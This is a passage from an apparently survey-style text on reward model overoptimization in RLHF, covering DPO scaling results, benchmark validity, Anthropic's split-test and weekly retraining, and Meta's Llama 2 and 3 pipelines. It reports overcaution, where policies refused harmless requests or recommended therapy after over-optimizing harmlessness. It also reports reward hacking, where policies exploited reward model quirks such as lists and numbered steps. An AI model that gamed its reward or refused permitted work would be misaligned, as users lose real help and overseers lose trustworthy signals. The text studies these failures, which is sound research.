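Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

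As the constraint loosened, win rates rose and then fell. Most of the loosely constrained 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, whereas the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. *RePO* (2025) later reported a similar rise and fall for another method of this type, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The pattern is probably not an artefact of simulated labels, since people made the Reddit comparisons and GPT-4 took no part in the training.

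DPO doesn't query a separate reward model about new answers, so its overoptimization needs a slightly different explanation. Its loss depends only on the answers in the training pairs and only loosely constrains how the policy treats all other answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. If one comparison prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest for any policy that is equally likely to give A and B. That includes a policy that gives each of them half the time, but also one that always gives C, which appears in neither comparison.

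DPO's own training statistics did not indicate the peak either. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly had any discernible relationship with the win rate.

### Benchmarks as predictors

A team would have less need to watch for the peak if it could tell in advance which reward models hold up under optimization. The usual test is accuracy on a fixed benchmark, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They then tested whether a proxy's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench predicted how much of the possible gold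 improvement its policy achieved. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect predictor, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

Those ten models differed only in their label noise, and benchmarks do much worse with reward models from different developers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the right answers are undisputed. They fitted the best-of-n curve to both the proxy score and the true score, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true one. They call this ratio γ, and it is zero when the scores match. It predicted well how policies performed after PPO, with an r² (the share of variation explained) above 0.7. But measuring γ takes more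 than 500,000 model runs for each reward model, so a benchmark that predicts it with far less compute would be useful.

The mathematics part of RewardBench explained at most about 3% of the variation in γ. Its correct solutions were short and written by people, while its incorrect ones came from a version of GPT-4 that tended to be wordy, so a reward model could do well just by scoring short answers higher. Kim and colleagues explained much more of the variation by using three correct and three incorrect solutions to each problem, drawn from a wide range of language models. When they required every correct solution to outscore every incorrect one, r² rose to 0.94 for one policy and 0.84 for another. But the tests that best predicted γ were not the ones that best predicted PPO results.

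*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to predict how models perform after RLHF, so the weakness may lie more in how existing benchmarks choose their answers than in benchmarking itself. Results from Wen and colleagues also suggest that the choice of answers matters. The most informative pairs for best-of-n took their better answer from the middle of the gold ranking, while those for PPO took it from nearer the top. PPO pushes the policy further, and a reward model needs to be accurate about the answers the policy ends up writing.

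### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its starting point, the gold improvement in their theoretical model is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

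where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second term is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In the model each answer's quality is independent of the others, so the comparisons carry no information about the rest. The policy can at best find the best of those 2M, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

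Adding comparisons therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Squaring their number, from about 550 to 300,000, raises it by roughly 40%. The formula also gives a rule for how hard to optimize, which is to let K grow in proportion to the logarithm of M. Beyond that point, the bound predicts only a plateau, but a policy that keeps following its proxy risks the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

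Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. With noise-free labels, the square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Plain ln M did almost as well, and slightly better in two of the settings with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

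The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. They have not yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy. Their alternative to best-of-n only reweighted answers they had already sampled.

### When the gold model is wrong too

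Gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model. They don't measure how far the gold model departs from people's judgments, which Gao and colleagues describe as the main limitation of their work. This gap appears in one of their examples, which lists the answers a proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 produced "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 produced an answer about tornadoes, at −0.34, and best-of-30,000 produced one about potholes, at 0.55. The pothole answer therefore counts as an improvement over the sponge in the experiment.

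Errors the gold model passes on to its proxies are harder to notice. Suppose the gold model gives the home-repair team's one-point bonus to numbered steps. Every proxy trained on its labels learns to do the same, and the policy learns to number everything. Proxy and gold scores rise together, so the experiment shows no overoptimization even if people would have preferred an earlier checkpoint. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than its proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains this as a way to imitate preferences too complex for a reward model to capture, but a larger gold model can still pass on its errors through its labels.

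Whether a proxy looks safe can also depend on which imperfect substitute for human judgment is used as the gold model. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model with unaltered labels as gold, best-of-n against the other nine caused almost no drop in the gold score. When they used one with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. The results differed even though all ten models had the same starting point and training pairs.

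A second evaluator offers some protection. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) counts a policy as "hacked" if its results improve according to the gold model but get worse according to GPT-4. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because the answers are right or wrong. Kim and colleagues calculated γ once with a gold reward model and once with the correctness of the selected solutions, and both versions ranked their 16 benchmark designs in nearly the same order. They had picked that gold model because it was the best at finding correct solutions among 64 candidates, which favoured agreement. Home-repair advice has no answer key, so a bias towards numbered steps could go unnoticed.

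## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: two reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Gao and colleagues could measure overoptimization because they had decided in advance to treat a gold model's scores as the truth. A company training a real assistant has no such model. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a second reward model on comparisons withheld from the first, and used it only to score the policy.

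The comparisons came from crowdworkers who chatted with Anthropic's language models and chose between two answers at each turn. Workers who were asking for help picked the more helpful answer, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) picked the more harmful one. The dataset for the split test had about 140,000 comparisons, including 96,000 on helpfulness.

### The split test

The researchers split these comparisons into two halves of about 70,000 and trained a separate reward model on each. They then used PPO to train a policy to get higher scores from the first model. The second model also scored the policy's answers during training, but those scores had no effect on the policy. To make the two models' scores comparable, they subtracted from each model's scores its average on several thousand held-out samples.

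Anthropic used seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times larger than the last. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Reward models of all seven sizes, trained on the second half of the data, then scored every policy, giving 49 pairings per set.

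The two scores agreed closely early in training. With 52-billion-parameter reward models, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the first model began giving the policy a higher average score than the second did. Chance differences between the halves can produce this pattern. For example, if the winning answers in the first half mention safety goggles more often than those in the second, the first reward model may learn a small bonus for goggles. The policy then starts to mention them everywhere, but the second model doesn't reward them.

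The figure of 150,000 is specific to this set-up. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 reward points. The researchers also capped answers in these runs at 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 128 in their other runs, which left the policy little room to exploit a reward model's tendency to score long answers higher.

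Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually received poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter model trained on the second half. The larger second-half models also separated the policies more widely, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign that they were better at telling good policies from bad. This evidence is weaker, because confident mistakes could also produce a wide separation. But Gao and colleagues found the same advantage for larger proxy reward models when a gold model did the scoring.

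### What a narrow gap can hide

Bai and colleagues warn that the split test is not conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let q be a policy's gain in true quality, c what it gains from errors that the two reward models share, and u what it gains from errors peculiar to the first. If the second model's own errors average out to zero on the policy's answers, then

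first score = q + c + u

second score = q + c

and the gap between them is u. The shared error c cancels out of the gap, however large it is.

Suppose the home-repair team trains two policies. Policy A numbers every step, and both reward models give the one-point bonus for numbered steps. Policy B gives better advice but has also learned some quirks of the first reward model.

| | True gain | Shared error | First model's own error | First score | Second score | Gap |
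|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

People would prefer policy B to the old model 71% of the time and policy A only 55%, even though policy A has the narrower gap and the higher score from the second model. A team that used the second model for early stopping would have less reason to stop policy A's run than policy B's.

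Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores from a set of judges can't reveal an error common to all of them without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. Their proof adds an amount to each answer's true quality and subtracts the same amount from every judge's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. In the example, the scores would be the same whether numbered steps are worth a point to users or both reward models overrate them by a point.

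Averaging several reward models has the same limit. If shared and individual errors have equal variance, averaging two models cuts the total error variance by a quarter, and averaging more models can never cut it by more than half.

### Why the two halves share errors

Some shared errors come from the labels. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, so both halves probably reflected the same people's habits. Bai and colleagues noticed, for instance, that workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Splitting the data by worker would have been a stricter test, much as OpenAI's split by customer was stricter than a split by prompt, but it would still have missed habits that most workers shared.

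The instructions given to workers can also introduce an error. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimizing for harmlessness. Red-teaming workers had always picked the more harmful answer, so the reward model learned what to avoid, but its data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. If such a dataset is split, both halves lack these examples. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

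Other errors arise earlier, before the reward models are trained on the split data. Anthropic's reward models all began as language models pretrained on the same large body of text, and were then trained on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that this shared background may have made the split test understate the problem.

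The researchers tested the effect of pretraining by training five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when one of them selected answers by best-of-n sampling, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its choices higher than reward models from other runs did. The difference remained in larger models.

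Reward models from separate pretraining runs still shared large errors. In one experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and trained a policy against the average of five such models. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparisons, so the workers had shown no visible preference for them, but about half of the trained policy's answers were lists. The reward models apparently all made the same error in scoring answers unlike those in their training data, and training each on different comparisons would probably not have prevented it.

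In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the starting model matters. They trained reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model on identical comparisons, then had them score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, about as many as in each of Anthropic's halves, this difference narrowed early and then persisted. With another dataset, it took around 100,000 comparisons to counter most of it. Two reward models built from the same Llama model would presumably share its bias, whichever half of the data each was trained on.

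Researchers can measure how far errors overlap if they have trusted labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did this for AI judges on public preference datasets. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so together they were worth about 1.45 independent judges. Three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

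*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, the developer made little difference among the strongest judges. They measured these correlations on fixed sets of answers, and the overlap may differ on answers from a policy trained against one of the judges.

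A reward model's design can narrow the gap between the two models' scores. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) repeated the split test with pairs of reward models trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. One model of each pair picked the best of up to 256 answers, and both models then scored the winner. With standard reward models, the two scores drifted apart as the number of answers grew. They drifted much less with a design in which a language model rates each answer on 13 qualities, such as factuality and readability, and a formula with 14 learned coefficients combines these ratings with the answer's length.

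Two sets of comparisons will usually produce similar values for so few coefficients. But the same language model supplied the ratings for both halves, so a mistake in its ratings would not show up in the gap. Better evidence for the design came from Claude 2, which had no part in the ratings. On Anthropic's data, it preferred the new design's best-of-16 choices to randomly chosen answers 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the choices of a standard reward model built from the same language model.

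### New comparisons every week

A second reward model may expose errors in the first, but it doesn't correct them. To correct them, Anthropic went back to its crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues had found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of such pairs in the data. Training a policy makes the shortage worse because it moves the policy's answers into that range. Experiments in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* give an idea of how much accuracy can be lost. A proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the policy's answers resembled those in the proxy's training data, and on 58% to 62% when they did not.

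Bai and colleagues therefore trained in rounds, each time having crowdworkers compare answers from their best policy and mixing the new comparisons with the old ones. They called this "iterated online RLHF", although each round retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch instead of updating them continuously. The policy always started from the model Anthropic had before any RLHF. The rounds were about a week apart, and about five weeks of training this way produced 22,000 new comparisons, all about helpfulness.

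New comparisons do little to correct a reward model if the answers are all alike, and RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied. To counter this, Anthropic deployed several checkpoints at once, some from different points in a training run and some from different rounds, so the two answers a worker saw could come from different models. If the home-repair team's newest policy numbers every step, a worker still has a chance to choose a plain sentence when one of the answers comes from an older checkpoint. Bai and colleagues describe this as only a partial solution. Using several at once also let them compare the checkpoints with one another.

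They tested their final reward model on held-out comparisons from three sources:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original model, before any RLHF | 74% |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually from 16 answers, with an early reward model | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 67% |

The same reward model produced all three figures, so the decline doesn't mean that retraining made it worse. Good answers are harder to rank because they differ less, and the model had fewer of them to learn from. Still, the reward model's ranking differed from the worker's a third of the time on the kind of answers its policies were now producing.

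Bai and colleagues also saw a sign of progress in the final reward model's scores, which rose with each successive group of answers. This is weak evidence, because earlier reward models had been used to select the second group for high scores and to train the policies that wrote the third. The final reward model was trained on much of the same data as those earlier models, so it probably shared some of their errors.

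### The equal-size comparison

Better evidence came from crowdworkers, who clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained only on the earlier data. But the newer policies also benefited from about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. To rule out these explanations, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers and another on the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers compared checkpoints from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

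The size of the dataset and the settings can't explain that result. People judged it, which matters because both reward models had been used to train the policies being compared. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. The prompts for reinforcement learning also differed, since they came partly from each run's own comparisons. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project, in which case the later comparisons may have had better labels as well as better answers.

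In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) kept the labeller fixed by using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate human choices for a much smaller Gemma policy. One of their methods resembles Anthropic's, retraining the policy and a separate reward model from scratch after every 25,600 choices. They report that more frequent retraining brings more benefit but takes more computation. Their preferred algorithm avoids the extra computation by making small updates to both models after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a policy trained in a single round on 200,000.

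Frequent updating accounts for only part of that tenfold saving, because the algorithm also uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which answers to compare. The simulated labeller supplied the choices, selected the checkpoint for the single-round method and produced the final win rates, although on separate prompts. Like other gold-model experiments, this one can't show what happens when real labellers are biased.

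### Where people and the reward model still disagreed

Bai and colleagues also tested the reward scores directly by converting the crowdworkers' comparisons of checkpoints into Elo ratings. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate, so they could plot the reward model's predictions and the workers' ratings on the same scale. The policies improved on both measures, but the reward model significantly overestimated the improvement, even after the weekly rounds of new data.

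Appendix B.4 of their paper considers three reasons, one of which is that the conversations differed. When the reward model scored a checkpoint during training, the policy wrote only the last answer in a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared wrote every answer. Bai and colleagues call this difference distributional shift. It is separate from the drift in a policy's answers that Gao and colleagues studied.

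Another possible reason is that score differences may not be additive. If checkpoint A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, the scores imply that people would choose A over C 98% of the time, but the true figure may well be lower. The remaining possibility is that the reward model overrated the later policies' answers.

To separate these causes, the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' own conversations. Its average scores there predicted much smaller gains than its scores during training had, so the change of conversations had a large effect. They then recalculated the Elo ratings using only the reward model's choice of winner in each pair, ignoring the size of the scores, but this made no significant difference. Bai and colleagues conclude that distributional shift explains "a significant proportion" of the mismatch, but they give no percentage. The rest is disagreement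 between the reward model and the workers about the same pairs of answers.

The split test could not have detected the distributional shift. Both reward models scored the same final answers to conversations that other models had written, so neither model's scores measured how the policy would handle a whole conversation.

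## Llama 2: reward models used at every stage for five rounds

Anthropic's weekly retraining produced about 22,000 new comparisons. The following year, Meta ran a similar cycle on a far larger scale to build Llama 2-Chat, a family of assistants with up to 70 billion parameters. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 14 weekly batches of human comparisons, totaling 1.4 million. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Meta used these comparisons to train a series of reward models and five successive versions of the assistant, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

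Many of the researchers at first preferred collecting example answers to collecting comparisons. But when they checked 180 of their annotators' examples against answers from the SFT model, the model's answers were often just as good. They stopped at 27,540 examples and had annotators focus on comparisons instead. From then on, most of the answers Llama 2-Chat learned to imitate came from earlier versions of itself, and a reward model picked them.

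Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward models to contain the same information as the chat model, since a reward model with less might reward made-up answers. But a reward model built this way probably contains the chat model's factual errors too.

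### One round, with each reuse marked

The table follows the last round, the only one in which the reward models did all three of their main jobs.

| Step | What happened | Whose judgement decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotators wrote prompts and compared answers from two model variants | People |
| 2 | Meta retrained the reward models on the enlarged dataset | People, through their choices |
| 3 | The 70-billion-parameter model wrote K answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the best | Reward model: first use |
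| 4 | Smaller models learned from the same selected answers | Reward model: choices carried over from step 3 |
| 5 | PPO trained the resulting policy further | Reward model: second use |
| 6 | Meta ranked the competing runs | Latest reward models: third use |
| 7 | Meta checked major versions | People and other judges |
| 8 | The new and previous versions both answered prompts in the next batch | People |

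Up to V4, Meta used only the fine-tuning in steps 3 and 4. The reward model that ranked the runs may have been newer than the one that selected their training data, but the two were trained on many of the same comparisons.

The home-repair team's one-point bonus for numbered steps shows how an error could build up over such a round. Suppose the policy numbers half its answers, answer quality has a standard deviation of one point, and K is 10. The highest-scoring answer, which becomes new training data, will then be numbered about 86% of the time. The smaller models learn from the same data, and PPO then rewards numbering again. Finally, if two runs are equally good but one numbers 86% of its answers and the other 60%, the reward model would score the first 0.26 points higher and predict that people prefer it 56% of the time.

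PPO made the heaviest use of the scores. Meta ran it for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 scored answers per policy. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. An unsafe answer that scored above the threshold on an untagged prompt would receive its helpfulness score as the reward.

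Meta also used the reward models for smaller tasks. One was to study the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the K answers are, by finding the setting that gave the highest top score. For some dangerous prompts, the policy wrote a second answer with an added instruction to be safe, and Meta trained on that answer only if the safety model scored it above the original. Touvron and colleagues describe the gap between the best and median scores among the samples as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best. This is a gain in reward score, and part of it comes from the reward model's errors.

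In another experiment, Meta trained six variants with different amounts of safety data and scored them with both reward models. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. But people trying the models noticed that those with more safety training were more cautious, and a separate classifier confirmed that they refused harmless requests more often. The effect was much larger on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, only about 0.05% of answers were false refusals, too few to show up in an average score however accurate the reward model was.

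### What each safeguard could catch

Meta's main protection against this circularity was the new human comparisons in step 1. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the policy's answers change, so they collected comparisons on the policy's latest versions before each new round. Like Anthropic, Meta kept the answers varied, in its case by taking the two answers in a pair from different model variants and changing the temperature.

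*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta project, measured how quickly a reward model's accuracy can fall. It covers 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One reward model chose correctly on 72.5% of comparisons from the latest batch in its training data, but on only 57.2% from the batch collected about a month later. On comparisons from live chats with annotators, its accuracy on later batches was between 50% and 51%, which is about chance. Retraining helped each time. In the last update, it raised accuracy on the newest batch from 61.9% to 74.2%, with no real loss on older ones.

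New comparisons become less informative as the policy improves. The share of pairs that Llama 2's annotators rated as nearly equal grew sharply from batch to batch. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on 54.7% of pairs where they saw little or no difference.

Meta also held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. This would expose a reward model that had memorized its training data or failed to learn from the latest batch. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points, so small changes would be hard to detect. The final models' accuracy, averaged over all batches, was 63.2% on helpfulness and 64.5% on safety, and some of the errors are due to noise in the labels. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on labels from single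 annotators, further training seemed to barely improve accuracy, but on pairs where three annotators agreed, it raised accuracy by about four points.

Held-out comparisons carry the same annotators' biases, and they measure the reward model's accuracy before the policy has trained against it. Touvron and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better Llama 2-Chat. Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest more caution, because proxy reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

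In a third check, three annotators graded individual answers from 1 to 7, and the average reward score rose with the grade on both helpfulness and safety. This was worth testing because a reward model's training doesn't guarantee that its scores mean the same thing across prompts. The test would have exposed scores that bore little relation to quality, but it could easily have missed the home-repair team's problem, because a reward model that gave numbered answers an extra point at every grade would still produce rising averages.

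The remaining automatic checks used judges from outside the main pipeline, including a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. This model could detect quirks specific to Meta's annotators or their instructions. Touvron and colleagues saw no divergence between its scores and those of their own reward models, and they suggest that the repeated retraining may have prevented such a divergence.

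Meta's own reward models had also learned from public data, which makes that result less reassuring. The public datasets that Meta lists contain about 1.5 million comparisons, more than two-thirds of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Anthropic's split test kept its two sets of comparisons separate, but Meta's own reward models and the general one could both have learned the preferences of StackExchange users. A general reward model may also be imprecise. One public model, from the Open Assistant project, agreed with Meta's annotators on just 53.8% of helpfulness comparisons.

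GPT-4 was a more independent judge, since OpenAI had trained it without Meta's annotation guidelines. It could therefore reveal errors that came from Meta's data, including errors shared by Meta's two reward models. Meta randomly swapped the order of the answers to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators 58.6% of the time on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety, less often than Meta's own reward models did. Some of that gap is expected, because Meta had trained its models to predict these annotators' choices.

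Human evaluation was the broadest check, but Meta used it only for major versions. Within a round, Meta compared competing runs first by reward score, so a good run that scored badly might never have reached a human evaluator. Style also influenced the human evaluations. On some factual questions that both models answered correctly, evaluators chose Llama 2-Chat because they preferred how it wrote.

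In step 8, Meta sampled answers from both the old and new versions. Annotators already had to compare pairs of answers, so this gave Meta another human check on whether the new version had got worse, using prompts new to both. The check could catch a bad choice of run soon after Meta made it. It was less suited to detecting the loss of a narrow skill, such as writing poetry, because a few bad poems hardly change an overall win rate.

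### Why V3 forgot how to rhyme

RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions of Llama 2 at writing poems with rhyming lines, although the versions were improving overall. Meta's researchers noticed this by reading the model's answers, not from a reward score.

Until then, each version had learned only from selected answers by the version before it, so V3 learned from V2's. Touvron and colleagues leave the exact cause of the forgetting open, but this procedure makes it easy to understand. Best-of-K selection can choose only among the answers a model writes. If V2 rhymed properly half the time, ten attempts would almost always include a properly rhymed poem. If it did so one time in twenty, ten attempts would include one only 40% of the time, and the reward model would still have to prefer it.

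Meta also restarted each version from the base model instead of continuing to train the previous one. A skill that V1 had learned could therefore carry over to V3 only if V2's answers still showed it or V3 learned it from another source.

In response, Touvron and colleagues added top-scoring answers from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2, to the training data. They say this improved the model considerably and fixed the problem, but they give no figures. Adding these answers would also preserve earlier versions' good answers on other tasks, including any where a decline had gone unnoticed.

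Reusing old answers could reintroduce errors that a newer reward model had corrected. The old answers were in the pool because they had scored well, perhaps under reward models that Meta had since replaced. If an early reward model had overrated numbered steps and new comparisons had corrected it, the old answers would put that bias back into the training data. Rescoring the pool with the latest reward model would reduce this risk, but Touvron and colleagues do not say whether Meta did so.

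### Three verdicts against ChatGPT

Meta compared each version with ChatGPT (the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5). With Meta's own reward models as the judge, Llama 2-Chat won more than half the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge on the same prompts, its advantage was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time. In the human evaluation of helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%.

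Most of the drop from over 60% with automatic judges to 36% with human raters may come from how ties are counted, rather than from the automatic judges overrating the model. In the paper's summary chart of GPT-4 verdicts, Meta removed ties by dividing wins by wins plus losses. By that rule, the human result is 36/68.5, or 52.6%. If the 60% figure follows the same rule, the gap is about 7 percentage points instead of 24.

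A comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) shows that a tie rule can even reverse the order of two judges. Both AI judges and people compared a policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning:

| Judge | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Majority of people | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 85% |

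The AI judges appear to favour the trained policy much more than people do when only wins are counted, but slightly less when ties are excluded. The two-point difference means little because the experiment was small and the annotators were not experts, but the way ties are handled can change the result of any such comparison.

The human and model-based evaluations of Llama 2-Chat also used different prompts. GPT-4 and the reward models judged answers to 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts from a validation set. People judged answers to a separate set of 4,173 prompts, over half of which were multi-turn conversations and none of which involved coding or reasoning. They chose the answer that was more helpful while also being safe and honest, so their criterion for a win may also have differed from GPT-4's.

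The human evaluation also depended on ChatGPT's system prompt, the text that tells an assistant how to behave. ChatGPT had no standard one, so Meta gave it Llama 2-Chat's, which stresses safety and respect. When Meta repeated the evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. The overall increase is about as large as the gap that remains after removing ties.

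The reward models can be compared more cleanly with GPT-4 because both judged responses to the same prompts. Touvron and colleagues expected GPT-4 to give Llama 2-Chat a lower win rate, and say that their own reward models may favour Llama 2-Chat. That is plausible, since Meta had trained the policy to score highly on them. But random errors by any judge pull a win rate towards 50%, so GPT-4 would also show a smaller lead if it were a noisier judge. GPT-4 might also have favoured ChatGPT, another OpenAI model, if AI judges favour models related to them. The reward models probably did exaggerate the lead, but these figures can't show by how much.

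Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern, with smaller gains between versions. Before their character model launched, people preferred each new version to the last in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model's win rates for the new versions were 53.6% to 57.6%. People compared the models in live chats, so here too their prompts differed from those the reward model scored.

### Who does these jobs in later pipelines

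Meta kept the basic cycle for Llama 3 but used the reward model at fewer stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. In each one, the best checkpoint from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill, generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a reward model selected which to use for fine-tuning. Meta then trained with DPO, mainly on the newest human comparisons. It chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. The training signal in the final stage therefore came from people instead of the reward model, although the answers they compared came from models trained on its selections.

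Meta also used the reward model to filter the fine-tuning data. It counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks. The two scores often disagreed, and accepting either one found more of the good examples in an internal test set. However, a mistake by either scorer could then let a bad example in. Requiring both would have made each scorer a check on the other, but it would also have discarded more good data.

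Meta checked Llama 3's code by running and testing it, which does not rely on learned preferences. Before Meta added this check, training the largest model on its own coding answers did not help and sometimes made it worse. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them after seeing the errors. Style still needed rules written by people. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data, and removed or rebalanced them.

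Meta also tightened the final human evaluation for Llama 3. The teams training the model could not see the roughly 7,000 evaluation prompts, so they could not tune the model to them. A "slightly better" rating did not count as a win, and the published charts leave out ties, so Llama 3's win percentages are not directly comparable with Llama 2's 36%.

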